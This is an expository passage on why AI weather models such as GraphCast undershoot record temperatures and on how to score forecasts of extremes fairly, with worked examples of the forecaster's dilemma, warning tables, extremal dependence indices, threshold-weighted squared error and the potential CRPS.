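The competing explanation is that a neural network cannot predict values far beyond those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if they had an implicit soft cap near a certain local value, and they suspect that the networks essentially interpolate between past weather patterns. Training adjusts a network only where there are data, so many different functions can fit the data equally well but diverge beyond the most extreme value, and some of them level off. A physics-based model can simulate values beyond that range because its equations of motion and energy still apply.

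The evidence suggests a cap but doesn't prove one. The shortfall appeared in all regions and seasons, in both test years and in different networks, even though record heat has very different causes in the tropics and at high latitudes. The gap between the AI models and HRES was also widest at short lead times, which is harder to explain by averaging alone because forecasts are least uncertain then. However, the choice of reference data complicates this comparison.

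The size of the slope would help distinguish the two explanations. In the example above, with an old record of 40 °C, averaging adds 0.1 °C to the shortfall for each extra degree of margin. A hard cap at 40 °C would add a full degree, so the forecast for a 45 °C day would be at least 5 °C too low. A soft cap would fall in between. Real curves are harder to interpret because they pool many places with different climates and different predictability. Until someone separates these effects, a shortfall that grows with the margin is only weak evidence.

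There are also reasons to doubt a strict cap. An afternoon of 45 °C was new to much of Washington State in 2021, but the training data contain many such afternoons in deserts, and the same network computes the weather for every cell. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point, and add that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record. Biegert and colleagues found that after the same statistical recalibration, the AI forecasts often held more information about extremes than HRES did. A strict cap would have removed that information by giving days of 41 °C and 45 °C the same forecast. Averaging shrinks the differences between forecasts but keeps much of their order, so recalibration can widen them again.

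Both explanations could be true. Wessel and colleagues, who favour averaging as the explanation, say that their results do not exclude limits on extrapolation. The most direct test of extrapolation is to remove extreme events from the training data and see whether the network can still forecast them.

AI models can also inherit errors from the physics-based system that produced their training data. Wessel and colleagues found a weaker form of the day–night pattern in the AI forecasts and suggest that the models inherited it this way. The 31 km grid of ERA5 also smooths peaks, so a network trained on ERA5 will learn the smoothed values.

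### Remedies in training

The remedy depends on why the model misses records. If the cause is averaging, adding hotter data will not help much, since a network trained on squared error will still average over the possible outcomes. An ensemble may not help if the cause is a range limit, because every run could stop at the same limit.

For averaging, the remedy is to train the network to produce a set of different forecasts and to score the set. Alet and colleagues did this with FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. In training the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of the outcome y, and its loss is

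½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

This is a two-forecast version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The first two terms penalize distance from the truth, and the last lowers the loss when the forecasts differ from each other. In the Thursday example, a network that forecasts 25 °C twice has a loss of 5. A network that forecasts 20 °C or 30 °C at random each time has a loss of 10 when both forecasts are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, and zero otherwise. Its average loss is 2.5, so training now favours the two real possibilities over 25 °C, which never occurs.

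This score is calculated separately for each cell, so it could produce patchy maps. FGN avoids them by drawing 32 random numbers for each forecast step and applying the same numbers to the whole globe. Neighbouring cells then vary together, so a single forecast contains one complete ridge instead of two half-height ones. GenCast instead varies its forecasts by starting from random noise and refining it in several passes. At least for heat, the performance of such models on the 2022 records counts against Zhang and colleagues' expectation that they would have similar problems with records.

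Developers can also keep the single-value forecast and change the loss to give extremes more weight. *Global Extreme Heat Forecasting Using Neural Weather Models* (2022) compared two networks on the 2021 heatwave, one trained with a loss designed for extremes. That network gave sharper and better forecasts of the onset at every lead time tested. Two days ahead it had the pattern right, but five days ahead it showed strong warmth in the region only over Washington and Oregon, not British Columbia. The drawback is that such a loss no longer trains the network to predict the mean, so its forecasts may be too extreme on other days.

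To address a range limit, Zhang and colleagues suggest training on more extreme data. Physics-based models can supply this by simulating warmer climates, or by restarting from slightly altered states just before a known extreme, as in the experiment that made the 2021 heat as much as 2.9 °C hotter. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, use a weather model that can calculate how changes to the starting state affect the result. They repeatedly adjusted the starting state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the storm turned west as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Its central pressure ended up more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They list training data as one use for such storms. The quality of this data depends on the model that makes it, and extremes generated by a neural network with a range limit may have the same limit.

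Zhang and colleagues also suggest hybrid models, such as Google's NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for processes too small for the grid. The equations can extend the forecast to conditions outside the training data. But the network still has to represent processes such as evaporation from very dry soil, which it has learned only from the conditions in that data.

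## Why scoring only the records misleads

Comparing models' errors only on the records set in a test year tends to favour forecasts that exaggerate extremes, because it leaves out the forecasts of extremes that never came. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). If the public checks forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster has to choose between an honest forecast and one that will look good if a disaster happens. The paper's example is the economists whom the press celebrated for predicting the financial crisis of 2007–08, but someone who predicts a crisis every year will eventually earn the same praise.

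### A simulation that the worse forecast wins

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part μ and an unpredictable part. Writing N(m, v) for a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the set-up is

μ ~ N(0, 1/3), and Y given μ ~ N(μ, 2/3).

Three forecasters predict an outcome Y that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and two thirds of that variance is due to chance. The "perfect" forecaster knows μ, the predictable part of Y, and forecasts it, which is the best anyone can do. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecasts the long-run average, 0. The "extremist" also knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it. If one unit were 4 °C, the extremist would add 10 °C to every day's forecast.

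| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, top 5% of outcomes | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | μ | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | μ + 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error is about ten times the perfect forecaster's. But on the top 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

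This happens because a very high outcome usually needs luck as well as a high μ. Two thirds of the variance is chance, so when the outcome is y, the perfect forecast is on average y/3. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.06, and the perfect forecasts for them average about 0.69, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecasts for the same cases average about 3.19, which is 1.1 too high. On the other 95% of cases, which a tester who looks only at extremes never sees, the mean squared error is about 0.6 for the perfect forecaster and 7.2 for the extremist.

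### Why selecting by outcome changes the best strategy

A score S₀(F, y) is a penalty for issuing the forecast distribution F when the outcome turns out to be y. The score is proper if a forecaster who issues the true distribution G can expect the lowest penalty:

E_G[S₀(G, Y)] ≤ E_G[S₀(F, Y)] for every F,

where E_G is the average over outcomes drawn from G. Squared error meets this condition when the forecaster issues the mean of the distribution.

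Scoring only the records amounts to multiplying each penalty by a weight w(y), which is 1 if y is above the old record r and 0 otherwise. If the true distribution has density g, the expected penalty becomes

∫ w(y) S₀(F, y) g(y) dy = C ∫ S₀(F, y) h(y) dy,

with h(y) = w(y) g(y) / C and C = ∫ w(z) g(z) dz.

Apart from the constant C, the right-hand side is the expected penalty under S₀ when outcomes follow h instead of g. Since S₀ is proper, the best forecast is h, which is the true distribution with everything below the record deleted and the remainder scaled up to 100%. The weighted score is therefore improper, and the same argument applies to any weight that varies with the outcome. Averaging over the number of records doesn't help, because it divides every model's total by the same number.

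In the earlier ensemble example, the honest forecast was a bell curve with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, which gave a 6.7% chance of passing the old record of 40 °C. Under records-only scoring, the best probability to forecast is 100%, and the best single number under squared error is the mean of all outcomes above 40 °C, which is 40.9 °C. On a cooler day with a mean of 30 °C and the same standard deviation, the chance of a record is about one in 3.5 million, yet the best single number is still 40.4 °C. Because that day counts only if a record happens, assuming a record can't hurt the forecaster's score.

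No weather centre forecasts like this, and a tester would notice one that did. But when two serious models are compared, scoring only the records still gives an advantage to the one that issues higher values, whatever the cause.

Some scores for probabilistic forecasts emphasize extremes and stay proper by weighting the thresholds inside the score instead of the outcomes. Lerch and colleagues see no equally obvious way to do this for single-value forecasts.

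### Two sensible forecasts whose ranking reverses

The extremist is an unrealistic competitor, so the second example uses a more realistic one. It is an illustrative calculation, not a result from any of the studies. It assumes that outcomes and forecasts follow bell curves. Values are in standard deviations of the outcomes, so an outcome of 3 is three standard deviations above average.

Forecast A is a conditional mean, like the output of an ideal AI model trained on squared error, and its correlation with the outcome is 0.92. Forecast B varies as much as the weather does, as a physics-based run should, and its correlation is 0.90. Over all cases, A has the lower mean squared error, at 1 − 0.92² = 0.154 compared with 2 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.200 for B.

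Now group the cases by outcome. The outcome equals A plus an error that A could not foresee, and this error is unrelated to A. The covariance of A with the outcome is therefore A's own variance, 0.92² = 0.846. When the outcome is y, A averages 0.846y, so it falls short by 0.154y. B averages 0.90y and falls short by 0.10y. Adding the scatter around those averages gives the expected squared errors:

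A: (0.154y)² + 0.130

B: (0.10y)² + 0.190

| Outcome | Average shortfall of A | Squared error of A | Average shortfall of B | Squared error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The two curves cross at an outcome of about 2.1. Fewer than 2% of outcomes are higher, but records fall in this range. Outcomes of 3 or more occur about once in 740 cases, which is roughly as rare as the 2020 heat records in ERA5 (one in 1,100). A tester who scored only such cases would choose B.

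As in the earlier example of a forecast that explains 90% of the variance, A's shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome, although no forecast made from the same information could have a lower squared error. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general version that does not need bell curves. Let μ be the ideal mean forecast for some day and p the chance that the outcome passes a threshold. Then

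μ = p × (mean of outcomes above the threshold) + (1 − p) × (mean of outcomes below it).

So μ must be lower than the mean of the outcomes the tester keeps, those above the threshold. Raising the threshold discards the lowest of these, so the gap widens or stays the same. For the earlier 37 °C forecast, the average shortfall is 3.9 °C on outcomes above 40 °C, 4.7 °C above 41 °C and 5.6 °C above 42 °C, although the forecast has not changed.

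The proof holds for a fixed forecast situation. Real curves combine many situations, and the mix changes as the margin grows, so the curves may not rise steadily even when the forecasts are ideal.

B beats A on extremes because it combines full variability with a correlation well above 0.85. Full variability alone would not be enough. A run picked at random from a perfect ensemble built from the same information as A varies as much as the weather, but its correlation with the outcome is only 0.92², or about 0.85. When the outcome is 3, the run falls short by 0.46 on average, exactly as A does, but it scatters more, so its expected squared error is 0.50 against A's 0.34. Its expected squared error is also larger than A's at every other outcome.

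A can also beat B without any new information. Multiplying A's forecasts by 1/0.92 moves each one about 9% further from the average. A's squared error at an outcome of 3 then falls from 0.34 to 0.21, and A beats B at every outcome. Its error over all cases rises slightly, from 0.154 to 0.160. A therefore lost on the extremes because of its scale, which a user who knew about it could correct.

Wessel and colleagues found a similar pattern within ECMWF's physics-based system. For the record heat of 2022, HRES was warmer than the ensemble average in more than 80% of cases and had a much lower RMSE. They attribute this to a single run not being pulled towards the mean, rather than to HRES being the better forecast.

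That explanation is probably incomplete, since a typical run from a perfect ensemble falls as far short of a record, on average, as the ensemble mean does. HRES must have had some other advantage. It used a finer grid and started from the best estimate of the atmosphere, whereas the 50 other runs started from altered versions of it. The reference data were also HRES's own starting states. The ensemble was also imperfect, with too little spread on the warm side.

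A companion study by Biegert and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the choice of cases affects the ranking. It compared HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022, starting all four from the same analysis fields and checking them against the same reference data. Scoring only the observed records favoured HRES. But HRES came last at longer lead times under a squared-error score that emphasizes extremes and also counts cases without a record. The AI models forecast records less often, so most of their penalty came from misses, while most of HRES's penalty came from false alarms, which records-only scoring leaves out.

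### Selecting by the forecast instead

A tester can avoid the problem by grouping cases by the forecast. If X is a calibrated forecast of the mean, then

E[Y | X = x] = x,

so on all the occasions when the forecast is 41 °C, the outcomes average 41 °C. This is true for every value of x, so it is also true for all forecasts above a record taken together. Any systematic gap that remains is a fault in the forecast.

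In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) explains the difference with supermarket sales. In the example, the forecast for each item is its true average daily sales, and actual sales vary randomly around that average. Items with a forecast of 5 will sell 5 on average, but the items that sold 5 may have had a higher or lower average forecast, depending on what else the shop stocks. For example, items that sold nothing on a given day all had forecasts above zero, so every one of those forecasts was too high for that day, even though each was the item's true average. For the same reason, the forecasts for the day's best sellers will mostly have been too low.

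In the two-forecast example, grouping by forecast gives the right answer. When A is 3, the outcomes average 3 and the squared error is 0.154, as it is for every other value of A. When B is 3, the outcomes average 2.7 and the squared error is 0.28. Grouping by outcome had hidden that B overstates its extremes. Lerch's extremist would fail even more clearly, since the outcomes would average 2.5 below the forecasts.

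But each model's own forecasts then determine which cases it is scored on. A reaches 3 about once in 1,800 forecasts and B about once in 740, so their errors come from largely different days, some harder to forecast than others. One way to get a common set is to keep only the cases where both forecasts exceed the record. Zhang and colleagues did this for HRES and the operational version of GraphCast as part of their response to the dilemma, and HRES still did better.

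Scoring only the cases where both forecasts exceed the record is safer than selecting cases by outcome, but it can still mislead. In a made-up example, the temperature is 30 °C plus two independent effects, a front and dry soil, each of which adds or subtracts 5 °C with equal probability. Model 1 accounts only for the front and Model 2 only for the soil, so each forecasts either 35 °C or 25 °C. Both are calibrated, since a forecast of 35 °C is followed by 30 °C or 40 °C equally often. If the old record is 33 °C, both models forecast a record only when both effects are warm. The temperature is then always 40 °C, so both calibrated models are 5 °C too cool in every selected case.

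If Model 2 now adds 3 °C to all its forecasts, its mean squared error over all cases rises from 25 to 34, while Model 1's stays at 25. On the joint cases, though, Model 2 forecasts 38 °C and misses by 2 °C, and Model 1 still misses by 5 °C. The exaggerating model scores better on these cases because agreement between the two models is evidence that was unavailable to either model when it made its forecast.

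A calibrated Model 1 has no bias on the jointly selected cases if the other forecast adds no information to Model 1's forecast, that is, if E[Y | X₁, X₂] = X₁. No forecast based on the same information can then have a lower expected squared error on those cases. The operational GraphCast and HRES start from nearly the same estimate of the atmosphere's state, so their information overlaps a great deal. The distortion in Zhang and colleagues' check is therefore probably much smaller than in the made-up example, though nobody has measured it.

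A joint set, which keeps only the records that both models predicted, also leaves out many predictions. Van Velthoven and colleagues examined forecasts for 2020 made two days ahead on a 1.5-degree land grid. HRES predicted 5,489 heat records and GraphCast 3,888, but both models predicted a record for the same place and time in only 1,716 cases. The joint set therefore excludes about 69% of HRES's predicted records and 56% of GraphCast's, including every false alarm that only one model raised.

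For wind, the selection rule reversed the ranking. These are the RMSEs two days ahead in metres per second, with ERA5 as the reference throughout:

| Cases scored | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Wind records that occurred | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Cases where both models forecast a wind record | 1.11 | 0.90 |

Pangu-Weather and FuXi also did worse than HRES on the records that occurred, but better than HRES when both models in the comparison forecast a record. Results for these joint forecasts were mixed when HRES-fc0 was the reference. HRES's advantage on wind therefore holds for the records that occurred but does not carry over to the joint forecasts.

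### When the effect is small, and what record-only errors are good for

The dilemma depends on how much of the outcome is unpredictable. An ideal mean forecast falls short, on average, by the outcome's distance from average times the unpredictable share of the variance. That share is the squared ratio of the forecast's RMSE to the standard deviation of the weather. If the temperature at a place has a standard deviation of 4 °C and a day turns out 12 °C warmer than average, the expected shortfall is 12 °C × (RMSE / 4 °C)².

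- If the RMSE two days ahead is 1 °C, the unpredictable share is 1/16, and the forecast falls short by 0.75 °C on average.
- If the RMSE ten days ahead is 3 °C, the share is 9/16, and the shortfall is 6.75 °C.

Lerch's simulation is a severe case because two thirds of the variance is unpredictable. By the same algebra, adding 2.5 to every forecast improves the score on the top 5% of outcomes only if the unpredictable share is above about 61%. When Lerch and colleagues varied this share, using forecasts that gave full probability distributions, the extremist won only where predictability was low.

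Smaller exaggerations improve the score on the hottest days even when the weather is quite predictable. With an unpredictable share of 1/16, adding any amount up to about 1 °C to every forecast would still reduce the squared error on the hottest 5% of days, while making the forecast worse overall. The differences between leading models are much smaller than that, often a few tenths of a degree.

How badly record-only scoring misleads also depends on which forecasts it compares. Suppose two forecasts are both exact conditional means, meaning that each is the average outcome given the information it uses, and one uses better information. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, the forecast with the lower error over all cases also has the lower expected error at every extreme outcome. Ranking GraphCast against FuXi on records is therefore less risky than ranking either against HRES, as long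 as both AI models' forecasts are close to conditional means.

Record-only errors still correctly describe how large the misses were. Someone who plans hospital staffing or electricity supply from a model's raw output needs to know that it was typically 2 °C too cool on the worst days, whatever the reason. Van Velthoven and colleagues keep these errors as a description to read alongside proper scores.

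A forecaster cannot correct for the average miss on record days, however, because nobody knows in advance which days will bring records. In Lerch's simulation, the perfect forecast was on average about 1.4 too low for the top 5% of outcomes. Adding 1.4 to every forecast would remove that shortfall but raise the mean squared error over all cases from 0.67 to about 2.6.

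## Scoring single-value forecasts and yes-or-no warnings

A fair score has to count every case, including the days when a model forecast a record and none occurred. The simplest way is to treat each single-value forecast as a yes-or-no warning. The forecast counts as a warning if it passes the old record, and a record occurs if the reference value passes it.

### The warning table

Every case then falls into one of four boxes. The counts below are from Finley's US tornado forecasts of 1884, which Stephenson uses as a teaching example.

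| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| Not forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct rejections |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. In the same year, Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never forecast a tornado would have been right in 98.2% of those cases. Correct rejections make up nearly all the cases, so the share of correct forecasts is a poor measure of skill at forecasting tornadoes, and a worse one for records. A model that never warned of a heat record on land in 2020 would have been right about 99.9% of the time.

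More useful measures compare the boxes in pairs:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of events that the forecaster warned of. Finley's was 28/51, or 55%. Machine-learning papers call the same number recall.
- The false alarm rate, F, is the share of non-events that drew a warning, here 72/2,752, or 2.6%.
- Precision is the share of warnings that came true, here 28/100, or 28%.
- The frequency bias is the number of warnings divided by the number of events, here 100/51, or about 2.

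Finley's false alarm rate is very low because the number of false alarms is divided by thousands of quiet cases, yet 72% of his warnings were wrong. Scores that use the false alarm rate can therefore encourage too many warnings. One is H − F, which Peirce proposed in 1884 and which gives zero to a forecaster who always or never warns. Finley scored 0.52. If he had issued another 100 warnings and only ten had come true, his score would have risen to 0.69.

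Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common the event is. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, give an example with 1,000 forecasts, a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If 100 events occur, there are 55 hits and 45 false alarms, so precision is 55%. If 300 events occur and both rates stay the same, there are 165 hits and 35 false alarms, so precision rises to 82.5%. A model can therefore have higher precision for heat records than for cold ones, or in 2022 than in 2018, only because more records occurred.

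### Why scores fade as events get rarer

Many of these measures also approach a fixed value as the event gets rarer, however good the forecasts are. Forecast B from the earlier example shows this. It varies as much as the weather does, has a correlation of 0.90 with the outcome, and is the same forecast in every row of this table. The last column is an index explained below.

| Threshold (standard deviations above average) | Events per 100,000 cases | Share correct | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Odds ratio | EDI |
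|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,866 | 91.4% | 0.73 | 5.1% | about 50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2,275 | 98.1% | 0.59 | 1.0% | about 150 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 135 | 99.9% | 0.45 | 0.07% | about 1,100 | 0.80 |

The odds ratio is the product of hits and correct rejections divided by the product of misses and false alarms. From the first row to the last, the forecast seems to get much better by the odds ratio but much worse by the hit rate.

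Ferro and Stephenson found the same pattern in 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the rainfall threshold, the hit rate and the false alarm rate fell towards zero and the odds ratio grew without limit. This happens because hits, misses and false alarms become rare at different speeds. From the top of the table to the bottom, events become about 118 times rarer, while hits become about 190 times rarer. *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events* (Ferro, 2007) adds that small counts make every such measure noisy. For example, Finley's hit rate is based on only 51 tornadoes, so its 95% range is roughly 41% to 69%.

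Ferro and Stephenson's solution is to measure how fast the hit rate falls compared with the false alarm rate. Their extremal dependence index is

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

If H = F^k, EDI simplifies to (1 − k)/(1 + k). A forecaster who warns at random has equal hit and false alarm rates, so k = 1 and the index is 0. If the forecaster catches every event, k = 0 and the index is 1. For Finley, ln F is −3.64 and ln H is −0.60, so the index is 3.04/4.24, or 0.72. For forecast B, the index stays near 0.80 at all three thresholds.

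A second version, the symmetric extremal dependence index, adds the corresponding terms for non-events:

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)].

It gives the same value whether the tester scores forecasts of "record" or of "no record". Finley's value is 0.75.

Neither index shows whether a forecaster warns too often or too rarely. Finley warned twice as often as tornadoes occurred, but his score of 0.72 doesn't reflect this. Ferro and Stephenson say that the extreme dependency score, an older score of the same family, should be computed only after recalibration, which means moving the warning threshold until the number of warnings equals the number of events. The frequency bias of the original forecasts is then reported separately. At Eskdalemuir the model forecast rain about 20% too often at low thresholds and about 10% too rarely above 4 mm.

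### Precision-recall curves

Recalibration matters a great deal when one model is a conditional mean. Forecast A from the same example has a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome, but its standard deviation is only 0.92 of the weather's. Here are both forecasts in 100,000 cases, 135 of which pass three standard deviations:

| Forecast | Warnings | Hits | False alarms | Recall | Precision | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
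| B | 135 | 61 | 74 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| A | 56 | 39 | 17 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| A plus 0.24 | 135 | 68 | 67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

In the raw forecasts, A misses more events and B raises more false alarms, so the better choice depends on which error is worse. Adding 0.24 to all of A's forecasts makes A warn as often as B, and A then has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than B.

A precision-recall curve makes this adjustment at many levels instead of one. Zhang and colleagues compute

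scaled forecast = forecast + gain × standard deviation of the forecasts,

and count hits and false alarms again for each value of the gain from −1.5 to 1.5. Each gain gives one point on the curve. A gain of zero gives the raw forecast, and a higher gain produces more warnings, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. In the example, adding 0.24 to A is a gain of 0.26. One model is better than another if its curve has higher precision at the same recall.

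Multiplying by the standard deviation lets the tester use the same gain everywhere, even though a shift of 1 °C is large in the tropics, where temperatures barely vary, and small in Siberia. Zhang and colleagues estimate the standard deviation separately for each model, cell, calendar month and lead time, from the forecasts for 2020. They justify the formula by noting that, if the forecast distribution has a fixed shape, using the formula amounts to choosing the same quantile in every cell.

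That justification holds only if the standard deviation measures how uncertain the forecast is. But the spread of a month's forecasts mostly measures how much the weather varied, which can differ from the uncertainty, for instance in a place where large swings are easy to predict. Each estimate also uses about 60 forecasts from the test year, so a strong heatwave raises the standard deviation in the same month that it breaks records. A forecaster would have had to set both the gain and the standard deviation beforehand.

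Precision and recall both leave out correct rejections. To include them, Zhang and colleagues also code forecasts and outcomes as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise, and compute the correlation between the two series. Finley's forecasts would get 0.38. For very rare events, this correlation is close to the hit rate when the number of warnings matches the number of events, so it also shrinks as events get rarer.

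### Threshold-weighted squared error

If the temperature reaches a warning threshold of 40 °C, a warning table counts forecasts of 39.9 °C and 25 °C as the same miss. Measuring the size of errors requires a score for the forecast value itself. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to make such a score emphasize extremes fairly, but Taggart (2021) provided one in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*.

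Taggart first shows how teams can exploit simpler rules. Suppose an agency compares two rainfall forecasting systems on heavy rain only. If a case counts when either forecast reaches 20 mm, a team can raise its own forecast to 20 mm whenever it expects the rival's lower forecast to score worse. If a case counts only when the first system's forecast reaches 20 mm, that system's developers can avoid every comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

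Taggart's score counts all cases and weights decisions instead. Imagine someone who can pay a fixed cost θ for something that will turn out to be worth y, and who pays if the forecast x is above θ. The decision is wrong when θ lies between x and y, and the loss is then |y − θ|. Adding up these losses over every possible θ, and doubling the total, gives exactly the squared error (x − y)². Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error adds up only the losses for θ at or above a threshold a, such as the old record. This gives four cases:

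- If x and y are both below a, the score is 0.
- If both are above a, it is the ordinary squared error, (x − y)².
- For a miss, with x below a and y above it, it is (y − a)².
- For a false alarm, with x above a and y below it, it is (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y).

If the old record is 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C for a day that reaches 43 °C scores 9, while a forecast of 43 °C for a day that reaches 38 °C scores 21, although both are wrong by five degrees.

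Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Paying θ brings an average profit of E[Y] − θ, so it is worthwhile exactly when the mean is above θ. Forecasting the mean therefore leads to the best decision at every θ and gives the best expected score. For the earlier day with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, scoring only records made 40.9 °C the best forecast. Under Taggart's score, the expected penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 37 °C and 6.3 for a forecast of 40.9 °C.

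A forecast of 20 °C for that day would also score 0.09, because all forecasts below 40 °C lead to the same decisions above 40 °C. The score should therefore appear next to the error over all cases. The tester can instead use a weight that rises smoothly through the threshold and never reaches zero, which makes the mean the only best forecast.

Taggart compared two systems in a simulation with 10,000 cases and a threshold of 10. The first system's errors had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, while the second's were much smaller below 10 and much larger above it.

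| Score | Uneven errors | Even errors |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, all thresholds | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Part from thresholds below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Part from thresholds of 10 and above | 3.53 | 1.36 |

The overall errors do not differ significantly, but the two parts, which add up to the whole, clearly separate the systems.

The score favours forecasts of the conditional mean, and so it favours AI models trained on squared error. In the Thursday example, where 20 °C and 30 °C are equally likely, suppose the threshold is 28 °C. A forecast of 25 °C scores 4 when the day reaches 30 °C and 0 otherwise, or 2 on average. Choosing 20 °C or 30 °C at random scores 4 for a miss, 36 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, or 10 on average. The 25 °C forecast gets the better score even though it would never have led to a warning. For this reason, Biegert and colleagues object to the measure when one of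 the models being compared is physics-based.

For a user to whom a miss costs far more than a false alarm, the mean is the wrong forecast to ask for. Taggart's method also covers quantiles. Suppose the agency asks for the value that the temperature has a 90% chance of staying below, and scores it by

(1 − 0.9) × (forecast − outcome) if the forecast is too high, and 0.9 × (outcome − forecast) if it is too low,

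after replacing any value under 28 °C by 28 °C. On Thursday, a forecast of 25 °C now averages 0.9 and a forecast of 30 °C averages 0.1. The agency has to announce the target in advance, however, and the developers of GraphCast and HRES never worked to this one.

### The potential CRPS

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, avoid setting a target. They put every model's forecasts through the same statistical correction and score the result, which they call the potential CRPS. The calculation has four steps:

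1. Collect all the forecasts and outcomes for one grid cell and one lead time, and sort them by forecast.
2. For a given temperature z, estimate the chance that the outcome passes z after each forecast. A higher forecast must never get a lower chance. Where the data break this rule, pool the neighbouring cases and give them all their average.
3. Repeat for every z. The chances for one forecast together make up a probability distribution.
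4. Score each distribution against its outcome with the CRPS, a proper score for whole distributions, and take the average.

Steps 2 and 3 are isotonic distributional regression, where "isotonic" means order-preserving. A made-up example with four days shows how it works.

| Forecast | Outcome | Passed 38 °C? | Chance of passing 38 °C after pooling | Fitted distribution | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
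| 34 °C | 35 °C | no | 0 | 35 °C for certain | 0 |
| 36 °C | 39 °C | yes | ½ | 37 °C or 39 °C, equally likely | 0.5 |
| 38 °C | 37 °C | no | ½ | 37 °C or 39 °C, equally likely | 0.5 |
| 39 °C | 42 °C | yes | 1 | 42 °C for certain | 0 |

The temperature passed 38 °C on the day with a forecast of 36 °C but not on the day with a forecast of 38 °C. This breaks the rule, so both days are given a one-half chance of passing 38 °C. The potential CRPS is 0.25 °C, although the raw forecasts were wrong by 2 °C on average. The worst possible value, about 1.44 °C here, is the score for forecasting the overall distribution of the four outcomes every day.

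No other set of distributions that keeps the order of the forecasts has a lower average CRPS on these data. The potential CRPS depends only on that order, so it stays the same if you subtract 5 °C from every forecast or squeeze them all towards the average. Gneiting and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes whose distribution depends on a "weather state". Four forecasters know the state but report different numbers.

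| Number reported | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| Mean outcome | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| Median outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

All four have the same information, and only the potential CRPS gives them the same score.

Biegert and colleagues adapted the method to extremes by counting only the part of the CRPS above a threshold. For monthly records, the threshold changes from month to month, so they subtract the old record from each forecast and outcome, fit the distributions to these differences, and score the part above zero. All cases count, so any probability that a fitted distribution gives to a record that did not occur adds to the penalty.

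The result measures how much someone who knows how to interpret a model's forecasts can learn from them about extremes. A forecaster may know that when a certain model forecasts 39 °C, the temperature often passes 40 °C. Biegert and colleagues argue that such a model is useful even though its forecast is too low. But the potential CRPS doesn't measure how well the forecasts work for people who take them at face value. In the four-day example with an old record of 40 °C, the model never forecast a record, yet the part of its score above 40 °C is zero, the best possible.

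### What happens without hindsight

In that example, the method could correct 39 °C to 42 °C only because it had been fitted to data that included the outcome. Fitting the correction on the test data makes every model look better than it is, especially a model with a large but regular bias, which the fit removes. Gneiting and colleagues accept that their measure is slightly optimistic for this reason. They expect another effect to offset it, because a real ensemble draws on more information than one number per day. When they compared the potential CRPS of HRES with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, the two were close. The potential CRPS was somewhat too optimistic one day ahead and too pessimistic at seven and ten days.

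Biegert and colleagues tested the objection with Pangu-Weather and HRES, the only two of their models with forecasts for all the years required. They fitted the distributions on 2018 and 2019 and scored them on 2020. For temperature, wind and pressure beyond the highest or lowest 1% of past values, the ranking of the two models mostly stayed the same, and their scores worsened by similar amounts. This is fair evidence that hindsight did not determine which model scored better at that level. However, the scores worsened by more than the difference between the models, and for pressure one day ahead they were about six times as high as with hindsight. The gap between scores with and without hindsight generally grew at more extreme thresholds.

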